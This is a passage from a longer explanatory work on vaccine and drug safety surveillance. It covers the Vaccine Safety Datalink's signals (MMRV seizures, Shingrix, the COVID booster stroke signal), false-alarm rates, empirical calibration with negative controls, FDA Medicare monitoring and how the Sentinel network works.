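A signal from the 2009–10 swine flu season illustrates a biased comparison. On March 31, 2010, the VSD's self-controlled analysis produced a signal for Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis, in adults who had received the inactivated vaccine. The cases did not cluster at any time after vaccination. When the researchers adjusted for season, the odds ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.63). *H1N1 and seasonal influenza vaccine safety in the vaccine safety datalink project* (2011) concludes that seasonal changes in the illness probably contributed to the signal.

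### MMRV and febrile seizures

The real signal concerned MMRV, a Merck vaccine that protects against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) in one injection. The FDA licensed it in September 2005, and CDC's advisory committee initially preferred it to separate MMR and varicella vaccines because it meant one fewer injection for children.

Researchers already had some reason to watch for febrile seizures, which are convulsions triggered by fever in young children. In trials, more children had a fever 5 to 12 days after a first dose of MMRV than after the separate vaccines. Researchers also knew that MMR caused about one extra febrile seizure for every 3,000 to 4,000 doses. The trials could not show whether the extra fevers led to extra seizures.

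*Connecting the data to the science* (Nelson, 2016) describes how, between 2006 and 2008, VSD researchers compared seizures every week in children aged 12 to 23 months who had received MMRV with seizures in earlier MMR recipients. MaxSPRT signaled after 43,353 doses, and the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination. That timing made a data error less likely, because a general change in how doctors recorded seizures would not be confined to those four days.

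The researchers then switched to a concurrent comparison group and checked the diagnoses against medical charts. They compared 83,107 doses of MMRV with 376,354 pairs of separate injections. The relative risk of a seizure 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Adjusting for the share of diagnoses that the charts confirmed raised it slightly, to 2.04. MMRV caused about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children who received it instead of the separate vaccines. At that rate, about 19 extra seizures would have occurred among the children vaccinated before the signal.

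A separate Merck-sponsored study at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California supported the finding. In February 2008 the advisory committee dropped its preference for MMRV. In June 2009, after a longer review, it recommended separate injections for the first dose unless parents preferred the combined vaccine after hearing about the risk. It still preferred MMRV for the second dose.

The VSD found this harm under nearly ideal conditions. The children were healthy and similar in age, vaccination was a single event with a recorded date, and seizures are sudden and frightening enough that parents seek care. Earlier research had also found that most seizures recorded in these databases were real. Most drug harms are harder to measure, particularly when patients take the drug for years.

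A different test might have found the harm sooner. Nelson later applied two other sequential methods to MMRV data from four sites in the FDA's Sentinel network. One, which tested the difference between two rates instead of their ratio, signaled after 17,321 doses, and the other, a logistic regression, signaled after 48,233. The faster method estimated a relative risk of 2.86 when it signaled, well above the final estimate of about 2. Early estimates tend to be too high because a test is most likely to signal when chance has added to the apparent harm.

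### Reassurance about Menactra

The VSD can also be useful when it finds nothing. In 2005 CDC recommended Menactra, a new meningococcal vaccine, for children aged 11 and 12. Soon afterward, VAERS received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The VSD was already monitoring the vaccine and had found no signal for the syndrome. Weekly updates still showed no increase, and the national vaccination program continued.

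Davis counts this as one of the system's main successes, though the statistical evidence was weak. Guillain-Barré syndrome affects about 1.5 people per 100,000 each year. If 100,000 VSD members had received Menactra, researchers would have expected only 0.17 cases in the six weeks after vaccination. If the vaccine had tripled the risk, there would still have been a 60% chance of seeing no cases, whereas a fiftyfold increase would almost certainly have produced several. The data could rule out a very large increase in risk but not a moderate one, and Davis notes that a firm answer needed a considerably larger study.

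### Shingrix and Guillain-Barré syndrome

Guillain-Barré syndrome caused difficulty again when the VSD monitored Shingrix, the shingles vaccine that the FDA licensed in 2017. *Active postlicensure safety surveillance for recombinant zoster vaccine* reports that VSD researchers tracked ten outcomes over 647,833 doses in adults aged 50 and over. Early on, the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome after Shingrix was 5.25 times the historical rate among people who had received an older shingles vaccine. The relative risk fell to 1.24 as more doses accumulated. A weaker signal for Bell's palsy, with a relative risk of 1.51, disappeared.

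*Prevention of Herpes Zoster* describes the ratio of 1.24 as still statistically significant. This is hard to believe, because an increase that small would take dozens of cases to establish and the VSD had very few.

Researchers then analyzed Medicare records for 2.1 million people who had received 3.7 million doses. They compared the first 42 days after vaccination with days 43 to 183 and found about 3.1 extra cases per million doses (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.6). *Off-Target Effects of Recombinant Zoster Vaccine* gives relative risks of 2.34 compared with the older vaccine and 2.84 in the self-controlled analysis.

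*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* uses the VSD's early signal as an example of a false positive. That label seems too harsh, because the Medicare study found a real, though much smaller, increase. At 3.1 extra cases per million doses, the VSD's 647,833 doses would have produced about two extra cases. With so few cases, chance could easily make the risk look five times as high one month and nearly normal a year later.

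### COVID-19 vaccines

For the COVID-19 vaccines, the VSD expanded its list to 23 outcomes, including narcolepsy, which had not been on the usual lists when Pandemrix came into use. The VSD's population had grown to about 12.5 million people by early 2023.

The researchers also adopted a new kind of concurrent comparator, because unvaccinated people differed from vaccinated people in too many ways. Shimabukuro and Klein (2023) explain the method in *COVID-19 mRNA bivalent booster vaccine safety*. If someone has a stroke on October 3, the researchers compare everyone who is 1 to 21 days past vaccination on that date with people who are 22 to 42 days past it. Both groups must match on age group, sex, ethnicity and health plan. Because everyone compared chose to be vaccinated and the date is the same, neither that choice nor the season should bias the result. But the method cannot detect a harm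 that persists evenly for six weeks, because it would raise the rate in both groups.

Klein and colleagues published interim results for the two mRNA vaccines in *JAMA* in 2021, covering 6.2 million people. They found no significant association between vaccination and the serious outcomes they had chosen to monitor in the 1 to 21 days after a dose. By January 2023 the VSD had found one true signal for a COVID-19 vaccine, according to *CDC & FDA Identify Preliminary COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Signal* (2023). That signal was for myocarditis, which doctors had already noticed in young men.

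### The stroke signal

In September 2022 Americans began receiving bivalent boosters, updated mRNA vaccines that targeted both the original virus and the Omicron variant. In late November the VSD detected a signal for ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain, among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's booster. The rate ratio was 1.92 early in the signal and slowly declined. By January 8 there had been 130 strokes in days 1 to 21 after vaccination and 92 in days 22 to 42, and the adjusted rate ratio was 1.47. The VSD found no signal for Moderna's booster.

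CDC decided in mid-December that the signal was persistent enough to investigate further. On January 13, it announced the signal jointly with the FDA, described a real risk as "very unlikely" and left its vaccine recommendations unchanged (CDC, 2023). The agencies said openness mattered for public confidence. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* criticized how they handled the news. The nine earlier false signals had stayed inside the network, but this one had lasted seven weeks and concerned a vaccine that millions of older people were receiving.

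Shimabukuro and Klein presented the first results of the investigation to the FDA's advisers on January 26. They had added a third group, people who were eligible for the booster but had not received it.

| Comparison, people aged 65 and over, Pfizer booster | Strokes in each group | Adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–21 and days 22–42 after the booster | 130 and 92 | 1.47 (1.11–1.95) |
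| Days 1–21 and people without the booster | 134 and 1,510 | 1.07 (0.89–1.28) |
| Days 22–42 and people without the booster | 83 and 1,081 | 0.76 (0.60–0.95) |
| Days 1–21 and days 22–42, with a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day | 40 and 20 | 2.00 (1.18–3.48) |
| Days 1–21 and days 22–42, with no flu vaccine on the same day | 60 and 58 | 1.03 (0.72–1.49) |

Most of the signal came from an unusually low number of strokes in the comparison period. Recently boosted people had almost the same stroke rate as people without the booster (a ratio of 1.07), but the rate three to six weeks after vaccination was about a quarter lower (0.76). Dividing 1.07 by 0.76 gives 1.41, close to the original signal. The pattern was the same among people who had received both the booster and the flu vaccine. The researchers expected about 34.5 strokes in each three-week period and found 40 in the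 first, only slightly more than expected, and 20 in the second.

It is unclear why the later rate was so low. The booster may have prevented some strokes by preventing COVID-19, which raises the risk of stroke. Chance is also a plausible explanation. Testing 23 outcomes for two vaccines in two adult age groups takes 92 tests, and the VSD's threshold was a one-sided p-value of 0.01. Running all 92 tests once would produce about one signal by chance, and the VSD ran them every week.

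Some of the evidence did point toward a real effect. Strokes clustered 11 to 22 days after vaccination. Reviewers also checked the charts of 24 patients at one site and confirmed 22 of the diagnoses, so miscoded records probably did not cause the signal.

Other systems had not found a signal, but they used different methods. According to slides CDC published, the FDA had monitored about 4.25 million Pfizer boosters in Medicare records and completed its planned surveillance without finding a signal. But the FDA compared its results with historical rates, while the VSD was the only US system that used a comparison group from the same period. A group advising CDC also noted that the FDA did not count transient ischemic attacks (brief blockages that leave no lasting damage), and that neither the FDA nor the Department of Veterans Affairs had examined same-day flu vaccination.

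The signal weakened as data accumulated. In April, Shimabukuro (2023) reported in *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* that the ratio had fallen to 1.26 and had stayed below the signal threshold for ten weeks. The new data included more strokes in the comparison period than in the risk period. On May 31, the FDA (2023) concluded that the evidence did not support the existence of a safety problem.

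Several teams then studied the question with other methods, and most found no association. *Update on COVID-19 and influenza vaccine safety* (Shimabukuro, October 2023) summarized seven analyses from the United States, France, England and Israel. An FDA study of Medicare patients found more strokes after Pfizer's booster and a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine were given on the same day, but only in days 22 to 42. The VSD had found unusually few strokes in that same period, so the two results do not support each other.

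*Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,933 strokes at one of the VSD's health systems. The relative incidence in the 21 days after Pfizer's booster was 0.90. But among people under 65 who received a flu vaccine on the same day as the booster, the stroke rate over 42 days was twice the expected rate. After a chart review confirmed only 24 of the 37 strokes in that group, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

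The 2026 preprint *Ischemic stroke after bivalent mRNA COVID-19 vaccination and influenza vaccination* gives the fullest answer from the VSD's own data. Researchers identified 6,510 first strokes among 6.8 million people at eight sites. The relative incidence in the three weeks after vaccination was 0.94 for Pfizer's booster alone and 1.15 for the booster and a flu vaccine together, and neither differed significantly from 1.

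Weekly testing detected a possible harm within about three months of the booster's introduction, but finding out whether it was real took much longer. By January 11, 2023, Americans had received about 90% of the Pfizer boosters they would receive by early April. If the harm had been real, waiting to act until it was confirmed would have protected few of the people who got the booster.

### Harms the VSD is too small to find

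The VSD covers about 4% of the US population, which is enough to study seizures and strokes but not the rarest harms. If a vaccine doubled the risk of a disorder as uncommon as Guillain-Barré syndrome during a six-week risk window, MaxSPRT with the same settings as in the earlier intussusception example would produce a signal on average after about 4 million doses within the VSD. That would correspond to about 100 million doses nationwide if people across the country received the vaccine at the same rate. If the vaccine raised the risk tenfold, the average would fall to about 165,000 doses within the VSD, or 4 million nationwide.

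Harms confined to a small group are also hard to find, because the relevant sample is much smaller than the total. Delayed harms are hard to find because people change insurers. Nelson puts the turnover in health care databases at 20% to 30% a year. If a quarter of members leave each year, fewer than a quarter of the people vaccinated today will still be in the data after five years.

The records can miss short-term events as well. If someone receives a vaccine elsewhere and nobody bills the health plan, that person may appear unvaccinated. When an allergic reaction occurs on the day of vaccination, the electronic record may not show whether the reaction or the vaccine came first, so someone has to read the chart.

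### Pressures in 2025 and 2026

In 2013 Davis argued that vaccine surveillance depends on stable funding and on researchers' freedom to publish unwelcome findings. At the time, CDC funded the VSD in ten-year cycles, so its scientists did not have to keep applying for grants. In 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC, went through staff reductions, reorganizations and severe funding cuts, according to GIH (2026), an association of health funders.

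Vaccine policy also changed quickly. CDC's advisory committee revised several recommendations in September 2025, including those for MMR and COVID-19 vaccines, and in December it ended the universal recommendation for a hepatitis B dose at birth. In January 2026 CDC issued a new childhood schedule without a formal committee vote. In March a federal judge blocked changes to the recommendations. Such changes make the VSD's comparisons harder because, if fewer children receive a vaccine, data accumulate more slowly, and families who still choose it may differ more from those who do not.

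*Health Secretary Kennedy touts an initiative to study vaccine safety* (Stein, 2026) reported that the department's October 2026 plan for vaccine safety includes a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health to study vaccine injuries. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026) adds that the plan will require electronic health records to capture adverse events after vaccination. More complete records could help the VSD in the long run. But if doctors begin recording events they used to leave out, current rates will rise above historical ones even when a vaccine is harmless.

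## Why are so many statistical signals false, and how are they checked?

Many of the VSD's false signals came from systematic errors, such as unsuitable comparison groups or changes in how doctors coded an illness. A sequential test can't correct these errors, which keep pushing the estimate in the same direction as data accumulate, while chance errors tend to cancel out.

*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* shows the difference by simulating a harmless product. Each simulated person has a confounder, a trait such as frailty that makes them slightly more likely both to use the product and to fall ill. As the sample grows, the confidence interval narrows around a relative risk above 1. The simulation's formulas imply a value of about 1.17.

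More data can make a biased test less reliable. Suppose bias makes a harmless vaccine appear to raise the rate of an illness by 17%. A single test at the 5% significance level has roughly a 15% chance of producing a false signal if the background rate predicts 20 cases, and more than a 95% chance if it predicts 500.

### How many signals are true

The positive predictive value, the share of signals that are true, depends on both the test and how many of the monitored harms are real. Suppose researchers monitor 100 pairs of a product and an outcome, and the product causes the outcome in 5 of them. If the test has a power of 0.92, as MaxSPRT does for a doubled risk when surveillance ends at 20 expected cases, it will detect on average 5 × 0.92 = 4.6 of the real harms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it will also flag on average 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 of the harmless pairs, so slightly more than half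 of the signals will be false.

If bias raises the false-alarm rate to 40%, the number of false signals rises to 38, and only about 1 signal in 9 is true.

| False-alarm rate | True signals | False signals | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.95 | 83% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.75 | 49% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 19 | 19% |
| 40% | 4.6 | 38 | 11% |

The same calculation can be written with odds:

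odds that a signal is true = (real pairs ÷ harmless pairs) × (power ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before testing, the odds that a given pair is real are 5 to 95. A signal multiplies those odds by 18 when the false-alarm rate is 5%, but by only 2.3 when it is 40%. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink's early record, one signal in ten was a real harm. That is close to the bottom row, but ten signals are too few to estimate the network's false-alarm rate this way.

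If only 1 of the 100 pairs had a real association, even an unbiased test with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about five false signals for each true one. Researchers can improve this ratio by monitoring only outcomes they already have some reason to suspect.

### A test of historical comparisons

A false-alarm rate of 40% is not unusually high for the most common type of monitoring, which compares the rate of a health problem among vaccinated people with its historical rate. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, measured how often this comparison is wrong. They used three American insurance databases and one database of electronic health records to study vaccines against swine flu, seasonal flu, shingles, chickenpox and human papillomavirus (HPV).

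The researchers needed outcomes for which they already knew the vaccines' true effect. They chose 93 negative controls, which are outcomes the vaccines should not cause, such as a bruised toe or hepatitis C. A computer search found candidates that resembled suspected vaccine harms in how common they were and how often they were diagnosed in hospital, and three clinicians reviewed the list. To measure missed harms, the researchers created positive controls by adding simulated cases to the four weeks after vaccination in the records, enough to produce a true relative risk of 1.5, 2 or 4.

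With no adjustment, the comparison missed at most 10% of the artificial harms. But the share of negative controls it wrongly flagged ranged from 30% for the HPV vaccine in Medicaid records to 100% for both flu vaccines in the electronic health records. These shares might have been higher if the researchers had kept negative controls whose rate in the population changed by more than 50% during the study.

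Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of the 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40% of the negative controls. The adjustment doesn't account for other differences in who gets vaccinated. For example, people with chronic illnesses and people who take particular care of their health may both be more likely to receive a vaccine.

The researchers also tried anchoring the background rate to a health care visit, by counting illness in the period after a randomly chosen outpatient visit rather than at any time in the general population. This makes the comparison group more like the vaccinated group, because people who have just been vaccinated have usually just seen a health worker, who may have recorded other problems too. For the swine flu vaccine, anchoring reduced the false-alarm rate from 100% to 50% in the electronic health records but raised it from 50% to 80% in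 one of the insurance databases. Combining anchoring with age and sex adjustment worked better, reducing the rate for the HPV vaccine in that insurance database from 70% to 30%. No version missed more than 20% of the artificial harms.

Historical comparisons were better for ranking outcomes than for deciding which ones to flag. In every analysis, a randomly chosen real harm had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen negative control at least 80% of the time. But the estimates were too high for both, so the usual threshold flagged too many outcomes. The estimates were also exaggerated and unstable in the first few months, when people are most likely to want results from a monitoring system.

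### Empirical calibration

Empirical calibration estimates how biased an analysis is likely to be, then adjusts the test to allow for that bias. Researchers first run the same analysis on a set of negative controls, typically 50 to 100. They assume the true relative risk for each is 1, so any difference from 1 must come from chance or systematic error.

Researchers then separate systematic error from random error. They work with the natural logarithm of the relative risk and assume that the systematic errors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They find the values of μ and σ that best explain the negative-control results, after allowing for the random error in each result. If chance accounts for all the scatter in the results, both will be close to zero.

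The last step is to test the outcome of interest against this distribution instead of against a relative risk of exactly 1. If the estimate has a standard error of *s*, the test statistic is

z = (ln RR − μ) ÷ √(σ² + *s*²)

Suppose μ and σ are both 0.2. A vaccine will then typically appear to raise the risk of an outcome it does not affect by about 22%, and about two thirds of such outcomes will have apparent relative risks between 1.0 and 1.5. Suppose also that the outcome of interest has an estimated relative risk of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.15. An ordinary test gives *z* = 2.7 and a one-sided p-value of 0.003, which looks like strong evidence of harm. The calibrated test gives *z* = 0.82 and a p-value of 0.21, so bias and chance could explain the estimate.

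Analysts can combine calibration with MaxSPRT by changing how they calculate the critical value. They simulate the whole surveillance period many times for a harmless vaccine, but multiply the expected number of cases at each look by a systematic error drawn from the fitted distribution. They record the highest log likelihood ratio in each simulation and set the critical value so that only 5% of the simulations exceed it. The critical value changes from look to look because the negative controls also accumulate data.

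*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error* tested the two adjustments together on records of the 2009–10 swine flu vaccine, analysing the 93 negative controls once a month for nine months. The historical comparison was already adjusted for age and sex and anchored to a visit.

| Method | False-alarm rate, historical comparator | False-alarm rate, self-controlled comparator |
|---|---|---|
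| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

For the historical comparator, correcting for bias mattered more than correcting for repeated looks. The 5.4% in the last row is only 5 of the 93 outcomes, so the true rate could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The self-controlled comparison needed almost no correction, but the researchers would not have known this without the negative controls.

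Calibration makes a test miss more real harms, as Li and colleagues found in every scenario they tested. In the example with μ and σ of 0.2, an estimated relative risk below 1.7 can never produce a signal at the 5% level, even with unlimited data, because the bias alone could explain it. The test would miss about 35% of harms with a true relative risk of 1.5, and about 3% of those with a true relative risk of 2. In simulations, calibration added almost no missed harms when the analysis had little bias to begin with.

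Calibration also left the ranking of outcomes unchanged in Li and colleagues' study. It sets a more sensible threshold but does not make real harms easier to tell apart from false ones. Researchers need a better comparison to do that.

### Do negative controls share the same bias?

Calibration assumes that similar biases affect the outcome of interest and the negative controls. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that epidemiologists disagree about how to justify this assumption. Some accept a negative control only if it shares the main sources of bias with the outcome under study. Supporters of empirical calibration require only that the product does not cause the control outcome, and rely on a large set of controls to represent the range of possible biases.

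Critics object that adding more controls doesn't help if the controls are unsuitable. For example, researchers can learn little about a bias that affects only heart disease from the rate of bruised toes. If the controls don't share the biases of the outcome being studied, the calibrated p-values may be no more reliable than the original ones, and using them still means missing more real harms.

The developers of the method admit that the assumption is "a leap of faith", but consider it a smaller one than assuming no bias at all, as in an ordinary test. They argue that nobody can know every bias affecting an outcome, so a requirement to match them exactly can't be met. To make the assumption more plausible, they use negative controls for the same vaccine. When they calibrated each negative control using all the others, the false-alarm rate was close to 5%. This is a useful check that the negative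 controls resemble one another, but it doesn't show that they resemble a suspected harm.

Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested empirical calibration on simulated patients with a confounder that the analysis did not measure. Before calibration, only 31% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. Calibration raised this to 91% when the same confounder also affected the negative controls, though to varying degrees, but only to 36% when it did not affect them.

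These results support part of each position. The negative controls had to share the source of the bias in the outcome of interest, but the amount of bias could differ. Unsuitable controls did little damage in the simulation, but in practice they could give researchers false confidence that they had dealt with the bias.

Researchers rarely explain why their controls are suitable. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls and report that only 4.3% gave a reason for assuming a shared bias. They recommend reporting calibrated and uncalibrated results together. They also warn that negative controls are sometimes poor at revealing errors, such as wrong diagnoses, that hide a real harm.

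Some monitoring programs use a single negative control as a simpler check. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT to the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. The study used colonic diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel, as its negative control because it usually needs prompt treatment, so its recorded rate should not have changed much during the pandemic. Diverticulitis produced no signal, while myocarditis and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), which the vaccines can cause, both did. This is some evidence against gross errors in the data, but one outcome can't show how much the bias varies between illnesses.

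### The Medicare signals

Calibration can reduce the number of false signals, but investigators still have to check the signals that remain. They usually start with quick checks of the data and the comparator, then move on to slower and more expensive work if the signal persists. The FDA went through these stages after its weekly monitoring of COVID-19 vaccines in Medicare records produced four signals.

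Wong, Tworkoski and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of COVID-19 vaccine safety among elderly persons aged 65 years*, report on 17.4 million vaccinated people who had received 34.6 million doses by January 2022. The FDA used MaxSPRT to compare 14 outcomes with historical rates. The four signals all followed Pfizer's vaccine:

- pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (relative risk 1.54)
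- heart attack (1.42)
- disseminated intravascular coagulation, or DIC, in which clots form throughout the body and use up the substances that stop bleeding (1.91)
- immune thrombocytopenia, or ITP, in which the immune system destroys platelets (1.44)

Chance was an unlikely explanation for the signals, which left bias or a real harm. Monitoring 14 outcomes for each of three vaccines required 42 tests, and the FDA had set the false-alarm probability for each test at 1%. If the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more signals in only about one in 1,000 such programs.

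There were early reasons to suspect bias. Moderna's vaccine uses similar technology, and people in the study had received almost as many doses of it, yet it produced no signals. When the FDA announced the findings on July 12, 2021, in *Initial Results of Near Real-Time Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines*, it noted that the VSD, the Department of Veterans Affairs and VAERS had not identified the same problems, and that many recipients of Pfizer's vaccine were older and had serious illnesses.

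### Data checks and a second comparator

Investigators first look for errors in the records. FDA researchers found no duplicate claims or unusual delays, but the mix of diagnoses had changed. Type 2 heart attacks made up 28% of heart attacks in the historical data and 46% in the vaccinated group. In this type, the heart muscle runs short of oxygen without a new clot in an artery, often because of another illness.

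A rough calculation suggests that this change accounts for most of the signal. For every 100 heart attacks expected, 28 would have been type 2 and 72 other kinds. The relative risk was 1.42, so 142 occurred, of which about 65 were type 2 and 77 were other kinds. Type 2 heart attacks more than doubled, while the rest rose by only about 7%. Doctors may have been using the type 2 code more often, or more patients may have had illnesses that strain the heart, such as COVID-19.

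The next step is to repeat the test with a different comparator. The researchers tried historical rates from the same calendar months, to allow for seasonal illness, and rates among flu vaccine recipients, who might use health care in a similar way.

| Comparator | Pulmonary embolism | Heart attack | DIC | ITP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original historical rates | Signal | Signal | Signal | Signal |
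| Same calendar months | Signal | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| People vaccinated against flu | Signal | Signal | No signal | No signal |

Only pulmonary embolism produced a signal with all three. The signal disappeared when the researchers used rates from the weeks just before vaccination began, when COVID-19 was already widespread. But when they counted only cases treated in hospital, the relative risk rose to 2.17, so minor or doubtful diagnoses could not explain the signal.

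The choice of comparator also affected which signals appeared when the FDA monitored children. Hu, Shoaibi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, tested 15 outcomes in the insurance records of 4.1 million vaccinated children. Two produced signals: myocarditis in adolescents, a known harm, and seizures in children aged two to five. The FDA had compared seizures with the 2020 rate, deliberately choosing a low background rate to avoid missing a harm. The 2022 rate was 2.2 to 2.4 times as high, probably in part because respiratory infections had returned after the first year of the pandemic. The seizure signal disappeared in all three databases when the FDA used the 2022 rate, but it remained for Moderna's vaccine in two of them with the 2019 rate.

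### Timing, confounders and medical charts

A real effect of a vaccine often appears within a particular period, as seizures did 7 to 10 days after MMRV, so investigators check whether cases cluster in time. In the Medicare data, pulmonary embolism, DIC and ITP showed no clustering after the first dose. Heart attacks were 4% more common in the first 17 days than if they had been spread evenly, but this cluster disappeared in an analysis that allowed for incomplete follow-up. The lack of clustering is evidence against a short-lived effect, but it can't rule out one that lasts for the whole four-week risk window.

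Adjusting for confounders is harder. The weekly monitoring had adjusted for age, sex, race and nursing home residence, but not for other illnesses. People who received Pfizer's vaccine had spent more time in hospital in the previous year and had more chronic conditions than other Medicare patients. The FDA then used a self-controlled design, which compares each person with themselves at different times and so removes lasting differences between people. It still had to adjust for season, COVID-19 infection and deaths. Deaths mattered because about a third of the heart attack patients in the study died, and patients who die early contribute little or no time to the later comparison period.

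Reviewers must also check whether the recorded diagnoses are correct. They confirmed 80% of a sample of heart attacks and 83% of pulmonary embolisms treated in hospital, but only 43% of disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC) cases and 4% of immune thrombocytopenia (ITP) cases.

With so few genuine cases, the ITP signal is very unlikely to have come from a real increase in the disease. If 4% of the expected diagnoses were correct and the number of incorrect ones stayed the same, the true rate of ITP would have had to rise about twelvefold to produce the recorded relative risk of 1.44. A small increase in wrong or provisional diagnoses is a much more likely explanation. Incorrect diagnoses can also hide a harm, since a vaccine that doubled the true rate of ITP would have raised the recorded rate by only 4%.

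### The full study

The FDA's self-controlled study covered 3.4 million people who received 6.4 million doses of Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine. The estimates below for Pfizer's vaccine are adjusted for season and wrong diagnoses, and exclude people with a previous COVID-19 diagnosis.

| Outcome | Relative risk in weekly monitoring | Relative risk in self-controlled study (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
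| Pulmonary embolism | 1.54 | 1.19 (1.03–1.38) |
| Heart attack | 1.42 | 1.04 (0.91–1.18) |
| DIC | 1.91 | 1.18 (0.44–3.13) |
| ITP | 1.44 | 2.15 (0.42–10.95) |

The result for heart attacks is fairly clear because the interval rules out all but a small increase. The intervals for DIC and ITP are too wide to show much, so the evidence against those signals comes mainly from the earlier checks.

The association with pulmonary embolism remained statistically significant, though the estimated increase was much smaller than in the weekly monitoring. But for booster doses, both Pfizer's vaccine (0.86, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.95) and Moderna's were associated with a lower risk. It would be strange for a vaccine to cause clots after the first two doses and prevent them after the third. COVID-19 can cause pulmonary embolism, and embolism cases rose and fell with infections, so undiagnosed infections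 may have biased both results. In December 2022, 17 months after announcing the signals, the FDA said it had found no new causal relationships.

By then, several large social media accounts, in English and Spanish, had falsely presented the monitoring study as proof that COVID-19 vaccines cause blood clots, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative.

The FDA's *Safety Assessment of 3rd Dose/Booster of COVID-19 mRNA Vaccines* (2022), the protocol for the self-controlled study, lists signals for booster doses too, with relative risks of 1.05 for pulmonary embolism and 1.11 for Bell's palsy. The lower limit for pulmonary embolism was 1.0001, which shows how small a difference can be statistically significant in a very large database. The self-controlled study did not confirm that increase, but it found a slightly higher risk of Bell's palsy after both vaccines. For Pfizer's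 booster, the relative risk was 1.17 (95% interval 1.06 to 1.29), and the study's main analysis estimated about 3 excess cases per 100,000 doses.

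## How does FDA Sentinel search insurance records, and what has it changed?

The FDA monitored COVID-19 vaccines in Medicare's insurance records, and it studies drugs in the same kind of data, mainly through Sentinel. This network lets researchers analyze the records of more than 100 million people while insurers keep the data. Most of the records are insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. Claims show which medicines people collected and which illnesses doctors recorded, but they rarely include test results or doctors' notes. This missing detail has limited Sentinel far more often than a shortage of patients has.

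### From a pilot to a national network

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required the agency to build an active surveillance system with data on 100 million people. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008, according to *Application of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science*. Norén and colleagues report that the pilot, Mini-Sentinel, began in 2009 and the full system launched in 2016.

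By April 2024, the network held 1.3 billion person-years of records and had 128.7 million people actively enrolled, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The records contain 371 million patient identifiers, more than the US population, presumably because the data go back to 2000 and people who change insurers can get a new identifier. Each identifier has about 3.5 years of data on average, which is ample for detecting a reaction that appears within weeks but short for detecting a cancer that takes years to develop.

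Such a large network can count harms too rare for a trial to detect. At the rate seen with the current rotavirus vaccines, a million vaccinated infants would have 10 to 60 extra cases of intussusception. In a trial of 70,000 infants, half of them vaccinated, there would be about two extra cases at most.

The FDA decides which questions to study and how to act on the answers. Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a health insurer in Massachusetts, runs the network under contract. In March 2026 the FDA gave the insurer an 18-month extension worth up to $31.7 million, or about $21 million a year, according to HigherGov's *Sentinel 2.0 Bridge Contract* (2026).

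The system's full cost is unclear. Fees that drug companies pay the FDA cover part of it, and the agency's own budget covers the rest. When the companies' negotiators asked in December 2025 for total spending by year and source, the FDA replied that past costs were a poor guide to future ones and referred them to a forthcoming contract notice. The law that authorizes the fees expires in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA published a proposed agreement for the five years after that. During the negotiations, the agency had asked for enough to maintain Sentinel but not to expand it, according to its minutes, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025).

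### How a search works

Sentinel's data partners, which include private and public insurers, convert their records to a common format, so a prescription or diagnosis appears in the same place, under the same kind of code, in every partner's files. To study a drug, FDA researchers specify who counts as a new user, which patients to compare them with, which diagnosis codes define the harm and how long to follow people. The operations center puts these choices into a standard program and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program on its own data and returns summary results, which the center combines.

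The center has to compare the two drugs within each insurer before combining the results. Suppose one insurer's members have 40 heart attacks in 8,000 person-years on a new drug and 30 in 7,500 on an older one, or 5 and 4 per 1,000 person-years. A second insurer's members are younger and have 12 heart attacks in 4,000 person-years on the new drug and 24 in 10,000 on the older one, or 3 and 2.4 per 1,000. The relative risk is 1.25 at each insurer. But if the center added up the heart attacks and person-years across insurers first, it would get a relative risk of 1.40, because a larger share of the new drug's users belong to the insurer with older members.

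This arrangement made it easier for insurers to take part, because patients' records stay where they are and each insurer keeps control of its private and commercially valuable data. It also saves time, since researchers can reuse the same programs, whereas the early VSD had to build a dataset for every question.

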